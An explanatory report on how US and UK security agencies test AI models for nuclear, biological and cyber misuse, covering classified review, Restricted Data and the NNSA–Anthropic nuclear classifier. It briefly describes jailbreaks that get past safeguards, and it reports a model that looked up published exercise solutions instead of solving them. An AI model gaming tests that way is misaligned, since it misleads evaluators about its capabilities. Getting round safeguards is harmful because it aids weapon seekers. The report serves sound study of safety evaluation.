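# National security agencies as reviewers of AI misuse risk

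## Weapons-related AI misuse and the bodies that review it

In a national security review of AI, intelligence, defence and nuclear-weapons agencies, or people they have vetted, test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into important computer systems. In November 2024, a testing office in the US Commerce Department formed a joint taskforce for this work with the Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials, including the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to set up a secret test of how well models can attack computers. Britain also has a testing institute.

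The national security agencies that review AI misuse risk know things about weapons and cyberattacks that AI companies do not. They also keep much of what they find secret, so a developer can cite a favourable result as evidence of safety, but hardly anyone outside government can check it.

### Misuse risk and uplift

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this malicious use and separates it from malfunction, where a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. An engineer who checks a chatbot's answers for errors could find a malfunction, such as a wrong dose given to a patient. The same check would not flag correct advice on enriching uranium given to someone who wants a bomb.

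Bengio and colleagues report that several AI developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in developing a biological weapon. Company security teams have also found state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of causing a given harm, compared with their chance without it. A model that recites a physics textbook gives almost no uplift, because the textbook is already in the library. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 determined amateurs could complete some dangerous step using only the internet, and 5 in 100 could do it with a model as well. The uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of two and a half. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much damage one success does. Researchers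 measure uplift by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only the baseline tools. Nobody can run such a study to completion for a nuclear weapon, so testers measure uplift on parts of the task and use the results to judge the uplift for the whole.

Misuse risk also depends on who the user is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A state weapons programme, which has money and physicists, would want quite different help.

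### Accidents and adversaries

Average performance is a poor guide to misuse risk because an adversary looks for the weakest point and returns to it once it has failed. The causes of an accident do not adapt in this way. A bolt rusts at the same rate whether or not an inspector has looked at it, so engineers can count how often bolts fail and add a safety margin.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse these requests and run classifiers, automated filters that label a conversation as concerning or benign, on what users type and what the model answers. They also monitor accounts and ban users who keep asking. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that these safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which Clymer and colleagues define as a simple procedure that rewrites any question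 so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, and an attacker who tried fifty times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Independence is a simplification, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works, while developers patch the holes they hear about. Safeguards can also become less effective after release simply because more people are attacking them. For this reason, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper keeps a red team (people with an incentive to find ways round the safeguards) at work for as long as the model is on offer.

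### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases predate modern AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which the argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case".

In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer wants to release an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help with some large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant with its safeguards on keeps the expected harm below a set threshold. The supporting argument is roughly that the assistant could add to this harm only by helping novices along one route, that the safeguards make that route too laborious to be worth much, and that the developer will keep the safeguards working. The evidence is mainly a record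 of how long the red team needed to get answers to a set of harmful requests.

Experts on the threat write those requests. If the requests look nothing like what a real weapon-builder would ask, the red team's hours are weak evidence and the top claim loses its support. For nuclear weapons and some kinds of cyberattack, many of the people best able to write realistic requests work under secrecy rules.

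### Classified information and clearances

Governments keep classified information secret because its release would harm national security. US officials sort it by the severity of that harm. According to CBS News (2022), the release of confidential information would cause "damage", secret information "serious damage" and top secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The system grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Lieutenant General Leslie Groves, who led the project, later wrote that he was keeping the work from the Germans, the Japanese and the Russians, and also from "those who would interfere", including Congress.

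Secret information on nuclear weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data, and is classified from the moment anyone produces it. US rules on classified information as a whole come from a mixture of executive orders, statutes and administrative directives (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

A security clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. Government employees and private contractors who work for the government can hold one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*, a cleared person should also have a "need to know" the particular material before seeing it. An engineer at an AI company might hold a top secret clearance and still have no right to read an agency's findings about the company's own model.

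The questions an agency uses to test whether a model could help a foreign weapons programme can themselves be sensitive. A physicist in that programme who read them could see which steps the agency considers difficult and which shortcuts it knows about. The answer key might contain secrets outright. The pass mark would show how much help the agency considers too much, and the programme could use a published result to choose a model.

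In 2026 several AI developers told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

A more mundane reason to hide a test is that once its questions circulate online, developers may unintentionally train a model on them, and the model's score then overstates what it can do. Any company can keep its own tests private, so this problem does not by itself justify classified review, in which the tests, the results or both are state secrets. The case for classified review depends on the stronger concern about what an adversary could learn.

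### The reviewing bodies

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for preventing their spread.

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In August 2026 a top official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models; the deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The intelligence agencies have a large role in AI policy generally. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force. Federal agencies have had to call AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal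 agencies*).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department with the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026.

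The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models. It publishes more of its thinking than an intelligence agency would, and three of its researchers co-wrote the example safety case above.

None of these bodies is a safety regulator like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors to protect the public from their hazards. The commission can refuse or withdraw a licence, and it normally gives its reasons in documents that the applicant and the plant's neighbours can read and contest.

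The security bodies have missions besides reviewing AI misuse. The NNSA looks after a nuclear arsenal, and a model that its experts find harmless may still be very useful for fraud. The NSA breaks into foreign systems, so its staff may have a use for the abilities they are testing for. CAISI also has a commercial role. The Commerce Secretary has made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and NIST lists "American leadership in AI development" as one aim of the taskforce. The British institute has the purpose closest to a regulator's, but its task is to find out what models can do and inform the government, while others make and enforce the rules.

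These bodies have little formal legal power over a release. CAISI works through agreements with developers and hopes for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". The British government set up its institute as a research organisation without a regulator's powers. The NNSA can require that nuclear information be kept secret, but it has no general right to approve AI products. The June 2026 order behind the NSA's secret test, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. A developer can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the gap in coverage that would result if major developers did.

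In practice, review looks less voluntary. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He does not name the models or give reasons for the decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency used a legal power or the companies yielded to a request. The Congressional Research Service records one public case, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A body without licensing powers can evidently still take part in a process that keeps a model off the market.

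The security agencies write their assessments for officials with clearances and for the developer, who may receive only part of them, while a regulator writes for the public and, if a case goes to court, for a judge. Under the June 2026 order, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. CAISI is a civilian body, but the Congressional Research Service found that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing either.

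### From access to decision

To begin a review, reviewers need access to a suitable version of the model. A model that refuses every question about weapons will look harmless in a test of knowledge, however much it knows, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Reviewers test the ordinary version to see whether the safeguards hold. The length of their access also limits what they can try.

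Reviewers then test the model. They may give it a fixed set of questions or tasks, which makes it easy to compare models. They may let specialists probe it freely, which is closer to what an adversary does but harder to repeat. Or they may run an uplift study with human participants.

To judge a model from its score, someone has to decide how much capability is too much and then whether the model has it. At the NSA, the director makes both decisions after consulting other officials. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. The objection is especially strong when the threshold is secret, because a developer's own experts then cannot work out how close their model came to it.

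In the last step, the developer and the agency act on the review's findings. The developer may strengthen a classifier, delay the release or restrict the model to a few trusted organisations. It may also tell the public that a national security agency has examined the model, and use that as part of its safety case. The agency may warn other parts of government or use what it has learned to protect their systems.

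## What cleared experts can test that developers cannot

A security agency's review adds to a developer's own testing only if the agency's reviewers can learn something that the developer's staff and consultants could not. A clearance can help in three ways. It can give reviewers access to ground truth, the correct answers for grading a model's output. It can give them knowledge of adversaries, such as who is trying to build a weapon and where they are stuck. It can also give them permission to ask a dangerous question and keep the reply, which the law may deny to everyone else. All three matter for nuclear weapons, though ground truth matters most. In biology and chemistry, a clearance adds mainly knowledge of adversaries. In cyber, it adds both that knowledge and permission to test against sensitive systems.

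### Restricted Data and the missing answer key

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved control of nuclear weapons development from the military to a civilian commission. It also sought to keep sensitive nuclear research secret permanently, which the government had not generally tried to do before, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). The 1954 act that replaced the 1946 one gives the Energy Department authority over such information throughout the government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

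Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has removed from the category. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), new information that fits the definition is treated as classified until the Department of Energy's director of classification rules on it.

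Other information becomes an official secret only after an official decides that it needs protection, and only if the government owns or controls it. Unless the government was involved in the work, a physicist's private notebook can contain Restricted Data but no other kind of official secret. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column on press law, pointed out that with Restricted Data the government need not show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

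According to the eCFR, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that information produced privately in the United States, without a government contract, is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register without revealing the secret, a duty that also appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013). Lawyers could therefore argue over the status of a correct weapons answer that a company's model has produced but neither official has reviewed. The company would still have to handle the answer carefully, because the department's rules apply to any person or corporation that generates information that might be Restricted Data.

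A company that asks its model a hundred questions about weapon design needs the right answers to mark the replies. The weapons programme has them but can share them only with people who hold the right clearance and need to know. The company could instead pay physicists to work the answers out from scratch, but the better they did, the closer their answer key would come to being Restricted Data itself. They also couldn't check their answers with a friend at a weapons laboratory, because the regulations include a "no comment" policy for people authorised to hold such data. A company working alone therefore has to rely on public information. If its model gave a correct answer that went beyond the public literature, the markers would probably score it as wrong or leave it unscored.

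OpenAI faced this problem in February 2025 when it tested a model that researches questions on the web. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, the company used 222 unclassified multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a harder unclassified set on expert knowledge. It concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. It also said that the lack of classified information limited its ability to assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department.

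*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google had an outside group probe a model for nuclear and radiological risks, first with broad single questions and then with longer conversations on the riskiest topics. The group did not measure uplift, but it found the model's answers accurate and too thin on technical detail to act on. A competent physicist can often see that detail is missing, but it is harder to tell from public knowledge alone whether the details present are the ones a weapons programme needs.

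Cleared testers have permission, as well as knowledge, that a company's testers lack. When a model starts to give a promising answer, a company's tester has a legal reason to stop. A cleared tester on a secure system can ask for the next step and write it down, as NNSA staff could when they tested Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* calls such evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone".

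### The Progressive case

In 1979 an editor at *The Progressive* sent the Energy Department an article about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote the article, said he had taken all of it from unclassified sources. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act.

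In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government admitted that some of the material in Morland's article was public, but argued that it could still suppress public information that became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". Judge Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to pick out the relevant information from those sources and to guess correctly where they ran out. Warren blocked publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would enable anyone to build one in a basement.

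A language model can give its user some of the help that Morland gave his readers. It is trained on far more text than any one person has read, and it can pick out the useful paper and explain why another approach fails. A tester who only checked the model's answers for secret facts would miss this kind of uplift, since each fact might be public. A cleared weapons designer has a better chance of noticing it, because the designer knows which unworkable approaches have delayed real programmes.

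The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that already revealed the information. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopaedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. After a newspaper printed another letter, from a private citizen, the government dropped the case, and the article came out in November. The appeals court vacated the injunction, so it never ruled on whether the government can suppress what a private writer has worked out from public sources.

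Experts with access to the secrets disagreed throughout. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb, swore that the article's concepts were not in the public literature. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California, became the magazine's star witness. Meanwhile, a Milwaukee newspaper reporter had spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. In a recording from MPR (1979), a speaker for the magazine said that the court order barred him even from saying whether the reporter had got it right. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, Knoll, the magazine's editor, wrote that the government eventually conceded that two of its three "secret concepts" were already public, and said that Morland had got the third wrong. Knoll was a defendant and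 hardly neutral, but his account fits with the government's retreat.

A clearance helps reviewers recognise sensitive information in a model's output, but it may make them worse at judging what people could find without the model. Someone who has spent a career treating a fact as secret may not know that it has been in a library for ten years, and may then count the model's repetition of it as uplift.

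### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested how far people could get on public information. US analysts worried about which country would acquire nuclear weapons next, and called it the Nth country. In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as such a country and design a credible nuclear weapon from open literature. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

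The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists could use unclassified computing and technical help but had to avoid classified information. The laboratory isolated them from colleagues, and they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that an idea was good. They still needed clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data.

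Their final design was ready for a hypothetical test in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, told them that a device built to their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice for a briefing on the project called the design workable.

This result calls for caution, partly because the laboratory never built the device. Two reviewers there, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, critiqued the design, and the Nuclear Museum quotes them as saying that calculations with computer codes the three men lacked disagreed with the men's own. Government censors have blacked out so much of the critique that outsiders cannot tell how serious the disagreement was. The result also comes from one small team of unusual ability. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank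 suggested not, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

Even so, the experiment is evidence that secrecy alone does not keep a bomb design out of reach. Unlike the wartime scientists, Dobson and Selden knew that a bomb would work, and they had two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. The government still withholds the list of what they read, although every item on it was public. Withholding it applies the *Progressive* argument about collected information to a bibliography, which makes some sense because a reading list chosen by people who succeeded would save a newcomer a lot of time.

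The experimenters were confident in their design, but secrecy kept them from learning that it would work until after their final briefing, when someone with access to the laboratory's knowledge told them. AI companies have much the same difficulty verifying their models' answers. A state weapons programme might too, which gives reviewers good reason to be careful about what they disclose. Confirming that a model's answer is correct would help a foreign physicist who had received the same answer and did not know whether to believe it.

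The experiment covered only design, which is one part of making a weapon. Frank doubted that even stolen blueprints would be enough, since most technical people found knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. Skilled workers learn a good deal by practice and from each other that they do not write down. A weapon also needs fissile material, the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A cost estimate attached to the project's report attributed the major expense to producing this material, and assumed the salaries of several hundred people. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

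If cleared reviewers found that a model could reproduce secret design information, that would be a real leak, but the added risk would depend on who used the model. The information might barely increase the chance that a lone novice with no fissile material gets a working bomb, while it might save a year or two for a government that already had the material and some good engineers. A finding of "nuclear uplift" is therefore hard to use in a safety case unless the reviewers also say which users they had in mind.

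### Nuclear testing without secrets

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading AI developers, tried to make progress on nuclear risk without classified information. During 2025 it held workshops for AI and nuclear security experts with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026), the experts said at the outset that it was difficult to make progress without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. They turned from weapons development to the security of civilian nuclear facilities and materials.

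The experts considered the worst outcomes to be theft of material that could be used in a weapon and sabotage that released large amounts of radiation. They thought AI might help an attacker piece together scattered public information about a site, plan and rehearse an attack, or deceive the staff. The Forum presents these as theoretical possibilities that need more research. It expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones.

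The Forum suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models. There is a good case for this if the hard part of building a bomb is getting the material. But the Forum's claim that the secrecy problem "can be effectively avoided" this way looks too strong. The Forum also says in the same document that much of the critical information about security procedures and weak points at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified, and that without it developers struggle to design tests or decide how much capability is too much. A company that wants to know whether its model could plan a theft from a particular store still lacks the information it needs to judge the model's plan, because the people who guard the store hold that information.

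The workshops did avoid the need to discuss weapon design. The Forum now wants to develop tests that use no classified or sensitive information, in which nuclear experts would describe credible threats in general terms. Such tests could show that a model is good at combining public information about an invented site, but someone who knows the real sites would have to judge what that means for those sites.

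### Biology and chemistry

Biologists and chemists do most of their work in the open. Universities teach the methods, journals publish them, and hospitals and drug companies employ people who can carry them out. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear data secret from the moment it is created, but no US statute does this for data on biological or chemical weapons. A company can hire a virologist to write difficult questions and can keep the answers in its own files.

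OpenAI gave its web-research model six tests of chemical and biological knowledge, which included fixing failed laboratory procedures and answering questions about know-how that people usually learn through practice. It concluded that the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, and that OpenAI's models were close to giving novices meaningful help. This was a firmer conclusion than it reached for nuclear weapons. OpenAI warned about missing classified information when discussing the nuclear tests, but not the chemical and biological ones.

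Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the model in-house. The experts who probed the model's biological knowledge mostly thought that it could do most steps but left narrow gaps, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card.

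Outsiders can argue with a conclusion when the evidence for it is public. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence and found that most of Anthropic's case depended on the model's failures of judgement and guidance in sessions with human testers. Readers can decide whether that weakens the case. They would have much less to go on if a weapons laboratory had run the sessions and classified the transcripts.

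A clearance is most useful here for learning about the people who might misuse the model. Anthropic said of an earlier model, Mythos 5, that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A developer's staff can estimate what such a group would gain from the model, but they have little way of knowing how many such groups exist, or whether one has been stuck for two years on a step the model handles well. An intelligence agency might know from intercepted messages or an informant. Governments may also hold secret records of old weapons programmes, including the American biological programme that ended in 1969, that could show which methods failed and why.

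The value of this intelligence is hard to judge because outsiders cannot see it and agencies make mistakes. In 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the invasion the following year turned up no stockpiles. A reviewer who relied on a similarly mistaken estimate could overestimate a model's danger. Reviewers could also miss a small group that no agency had noticed. Intelligence can help a developer decide which threats to test for first, but the developer should not drop a test just because no agency knows of anyone attempting the attack.

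Legal permission matters less for testing biological risks than for testing nuclear weapons risks. Developers already ask their models dangerous biological questions under their own security rules, and the experts they hire can grade the answers. A government reviewer would have a clear legal advantage mainly when grading an answer requires classified information.

### Cyber

An engineer without a security clearance can usually tell whether a model's hacking attempt succeeded. If the attack gives the tester control of the target machine, it worked. OpenAI's 2025 tests used Capture the Flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's 2026 system card includes harder tests, one of them built around the Firefox browser.

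These tests can mislead in other ways. OpenAI found that its model sometimes looked up published solutions instead of solving the exercise, though the company also has private tasks that avoid this. A harder problem to fix is that the targets may not resemble the systems a serious attacker would go after. A model may be very good at breaking into practice machines but fail against a defended military network, or the reverse, and a developer usually has no such network to test it on.

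The NSA is better placed than developers to test for cyber misuse. Its staff defend networks and break into them, so they should know how sensitive systems are built, what unpublished flaws those systems have, and what methods foreign intelligence services use. They could build a test around a flaw that is in no model's training data, or check whether a model can do something that an enemy's hackers have been trying and failing to do. This is an inference from the agency's job, because the NSA does not publish enough for outsiders to tell how much of that knowledge goes into its classified benchmark.

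In cybersecurity, a national security agency's lead over outside experts is probably smaller than a weapons laboratory's lead over a university physics department. Private security companies investigate break-ins for their customers and see a good deal of what foreign hackers do. Independent researchers regularly find unpublished flaws, and they can confirm that an attack works by running it, without the government's help.

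Breaking into a computer without its owner's consent is generally a crime, so testers outside government work on their own machines, on practice systems, or on the systems of companies that have agreed to take part. A government agency can build a copy of a sensitive network, let a model attack it and watch how far it gets. If the network controls military equipment, a developer may not be allowed to know its layout, let alone build a copy.

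## The NNSA's classified nuclear tests and the filter built from them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appears to be the only developer that has publicly described NNSA tests of its models for nuclear risk. Agency staff began testing Claude on a classified system in 2024, and the results are secret. In 2025 the NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier they had built together. Anthropic runs it on some of its users' conversations to look for people seeking help with nuclear weapons, and has published a few figures on how well it works.

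### How the tests work

NNSA staff began their tests in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* broke the story that November and reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Its later system card for Claude Opus 4 dates the formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024, so the two organisations may have signed an agreement before testing began.

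The tests needed a secure system because an ordinary user's questions go to computers that Anthropic or its cloud provider controls. A weapons designer who typed in a question based on secret knowledge would disclose that knowledge to people without clearances.

The staff then red-teamed the model, looking for ways someone could use it to develop a weapon. The agency is also interested in radiological risks, which come from spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

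It is unclear from the public accounts whether the testers had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic used such a version for much of its biological testing of Claude Opus 4. If the NNSA had only the ordinary version, a reassuring result might be due more to Claude's refusals than to a lack of knowledge.

To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance" after the tests. If the NNSA reported that a new model was somewhat more helpful than the last one on some broad topic, Anthropic could train the model to refuse more questions on that topic or monitor conversations about it more closely. But Anthropic could not see which answers had worried the testers, so the agency would have to test the model again to check that it no longer gave them.

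The NNSA repeated the exercise on later models. Its pilot programme ran until February 2025 so that staff could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so at least some of the testing came months after the public could use it. Tests that late could shape the safeguards on the next model, but not the decision to release Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

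In October 2024 President Biden made this kind of testing a formal task of the Energy Department. In a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House (2024) gave the department, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" the capability to test AI models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk. The department needed facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret information about threats. Biden also wanted automated tests that staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely. The arrangements had to cover companies' private models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

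Within 180 days the department was to use these facilities to evaluate a frontier model, finishing no more than 30 days after the NNSA received it. Testers were to examine the model with little modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. Testing modified versions is sensible because a foreign weapons programme that had stolen a model, or downloaded an open-weight one, could make the same changes, so testing only the original might understate the risk.

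The department also had to report to the President at least once a year, summarising each evaluation, assessing whether the testing methods were good enough, and recommending any action needed, including action to stop models from disclosing Restricted Data. Agencies that tested AI had to share their results with the US AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute's own testing did not extend to nuclear risks, which Biden left to the Energy Department, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes the department's role as leading such tests for the whole US government.

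None of this required developers to hand anything over, and the 30-day period began only once the NNSA had the model. The deadlines for building the facilities, completing an evaluation and sending the first report fell in February, April and July 2025, all after Biden had left office. Because the reports were for the President, outsiders were unlikely to find out whether the department met the deadlines.

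In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, and it doesn't assign anyone to test commercial models for nuclear risk. The 30-day limit and the annual report are therefore gone, at least from public view. Trump also promised a classified annex within 90 days, which could assign such testing without the public knowing.

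The NNSA can still test models without Biden's memorandum. It had begun testing Claude six months before Biden signed it, and the Energy Department's authority over Restricted Data comes from an act of Congress, which a president cannot repeal. Trump's memorandum also tells the Energy Secretary and other officials to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure their AI technology, and it lists joint red-team exercises as one possible activity. But the partnerships are mainly meant to protect models from theft and copying, and a company could take part without letting the NNSA ask its model about weapons.

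By then a quarrel over military uses of Claude had put Anthropic's own partnership in doubt. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement. Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

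Some ties between Anthropic and the government survived the break. In May 2026 a spokesperson described the Commerce Department's separate testing agreement with Anthropic as ongoing (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In September, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reported that many agencies still used Claude and that the dispute with the Pentagon was in court. Neither report shows whether the NNSA is still testing new Claude models. The episode also exposes a weakness of voluntary review, since a company that falls out with its government customers may lose the only reviewer that can test its models against nuclear secrets.

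### Other developers and recent model reports

The nuclear laboratories also use OpenAI's models, but for research rather than misuse testing. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network for national security research. One of the practical obstacles to testing a model for nuclear risk is getting it onto a system where staff may discuss secrets, and Venado shows that the government can do this with another developer's model. A physicist who uses the model for research might well notice that its answers reveal too much about weapons, but that would be a chance discovery and couldn't replace systematic testing.

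The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios reports that the agreements let the government evaluate models before release. Energy Department experts may have examined these companies' models for nuclear risk through the TRAINS Taskforce without a public announcement.

In the system card, or report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, Anthropic states that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results. The card covers this in one paragraph, which gives no score, threshold or conclusion about either model.

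The biological part of the same card runs to many pages. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of five would add significant risk. It judged the result close enough to worrying that it could not rule out needing stronger safeguards. A critic can object that the groups were tiny or that a written plan is a long way from a weapon, but the nuclear tests are classified, so nobody outside the partnership can make equivalent objections to them.

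The silence also makes Anthropic's overall decision harder to interpret. At the time, the company had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not show that the model was below that threshold. The published evidence for this was mainly biological. Readers cannot tell whether the NNSA's findings agreed with that evidence or influenced the decision.

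Anthropic's newer thresholds do not mention nuclear weapons. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports findings on autonomous behaviour and on chemical and biological weapons, but the summary gives no nuclear result. The NNSA may have found little to worry about, or secrecy rules may have kept Anthropic from reporting what the agency found. It is also possible that the agency did not test this model, given the dispute earlier in the year.

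### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began work on a defence. The agency's staff could recognise a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons, but much of what made it worrying was secret. Anthropic's engineers could build a classifier but did not know what it should detect. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that help to separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled, so the public cannot read it, but it is not classified, which Anthropic says allowed the company's staff to use it.

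The indicators are not public, but an invented example shows how such a list could work. A student who asks why a reactor needs enriched uranium is asking for textbook information, but someone who asks how to obtain the uranium without inspectors noticing gives reason for concern, whatever the model replies. The NNSA could put "interest in avoiding inspectors" on a list without disclosing anything about how a weapon works.

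Writing the list this way probably weakens the filter. Some questions may sound innocent to everyone except a weapons designer, who would recognise an unusual material or measurement as a sign of real progress. Naming the material in an indicator would reveal its importance to every reader of the list, so the agency would have to leave the indicator out or make it vague. The filter might then miss the people who had made the most progress. This is an inference from how secrecy works, since outsiders cannot compare the list with what the NNSA knows.

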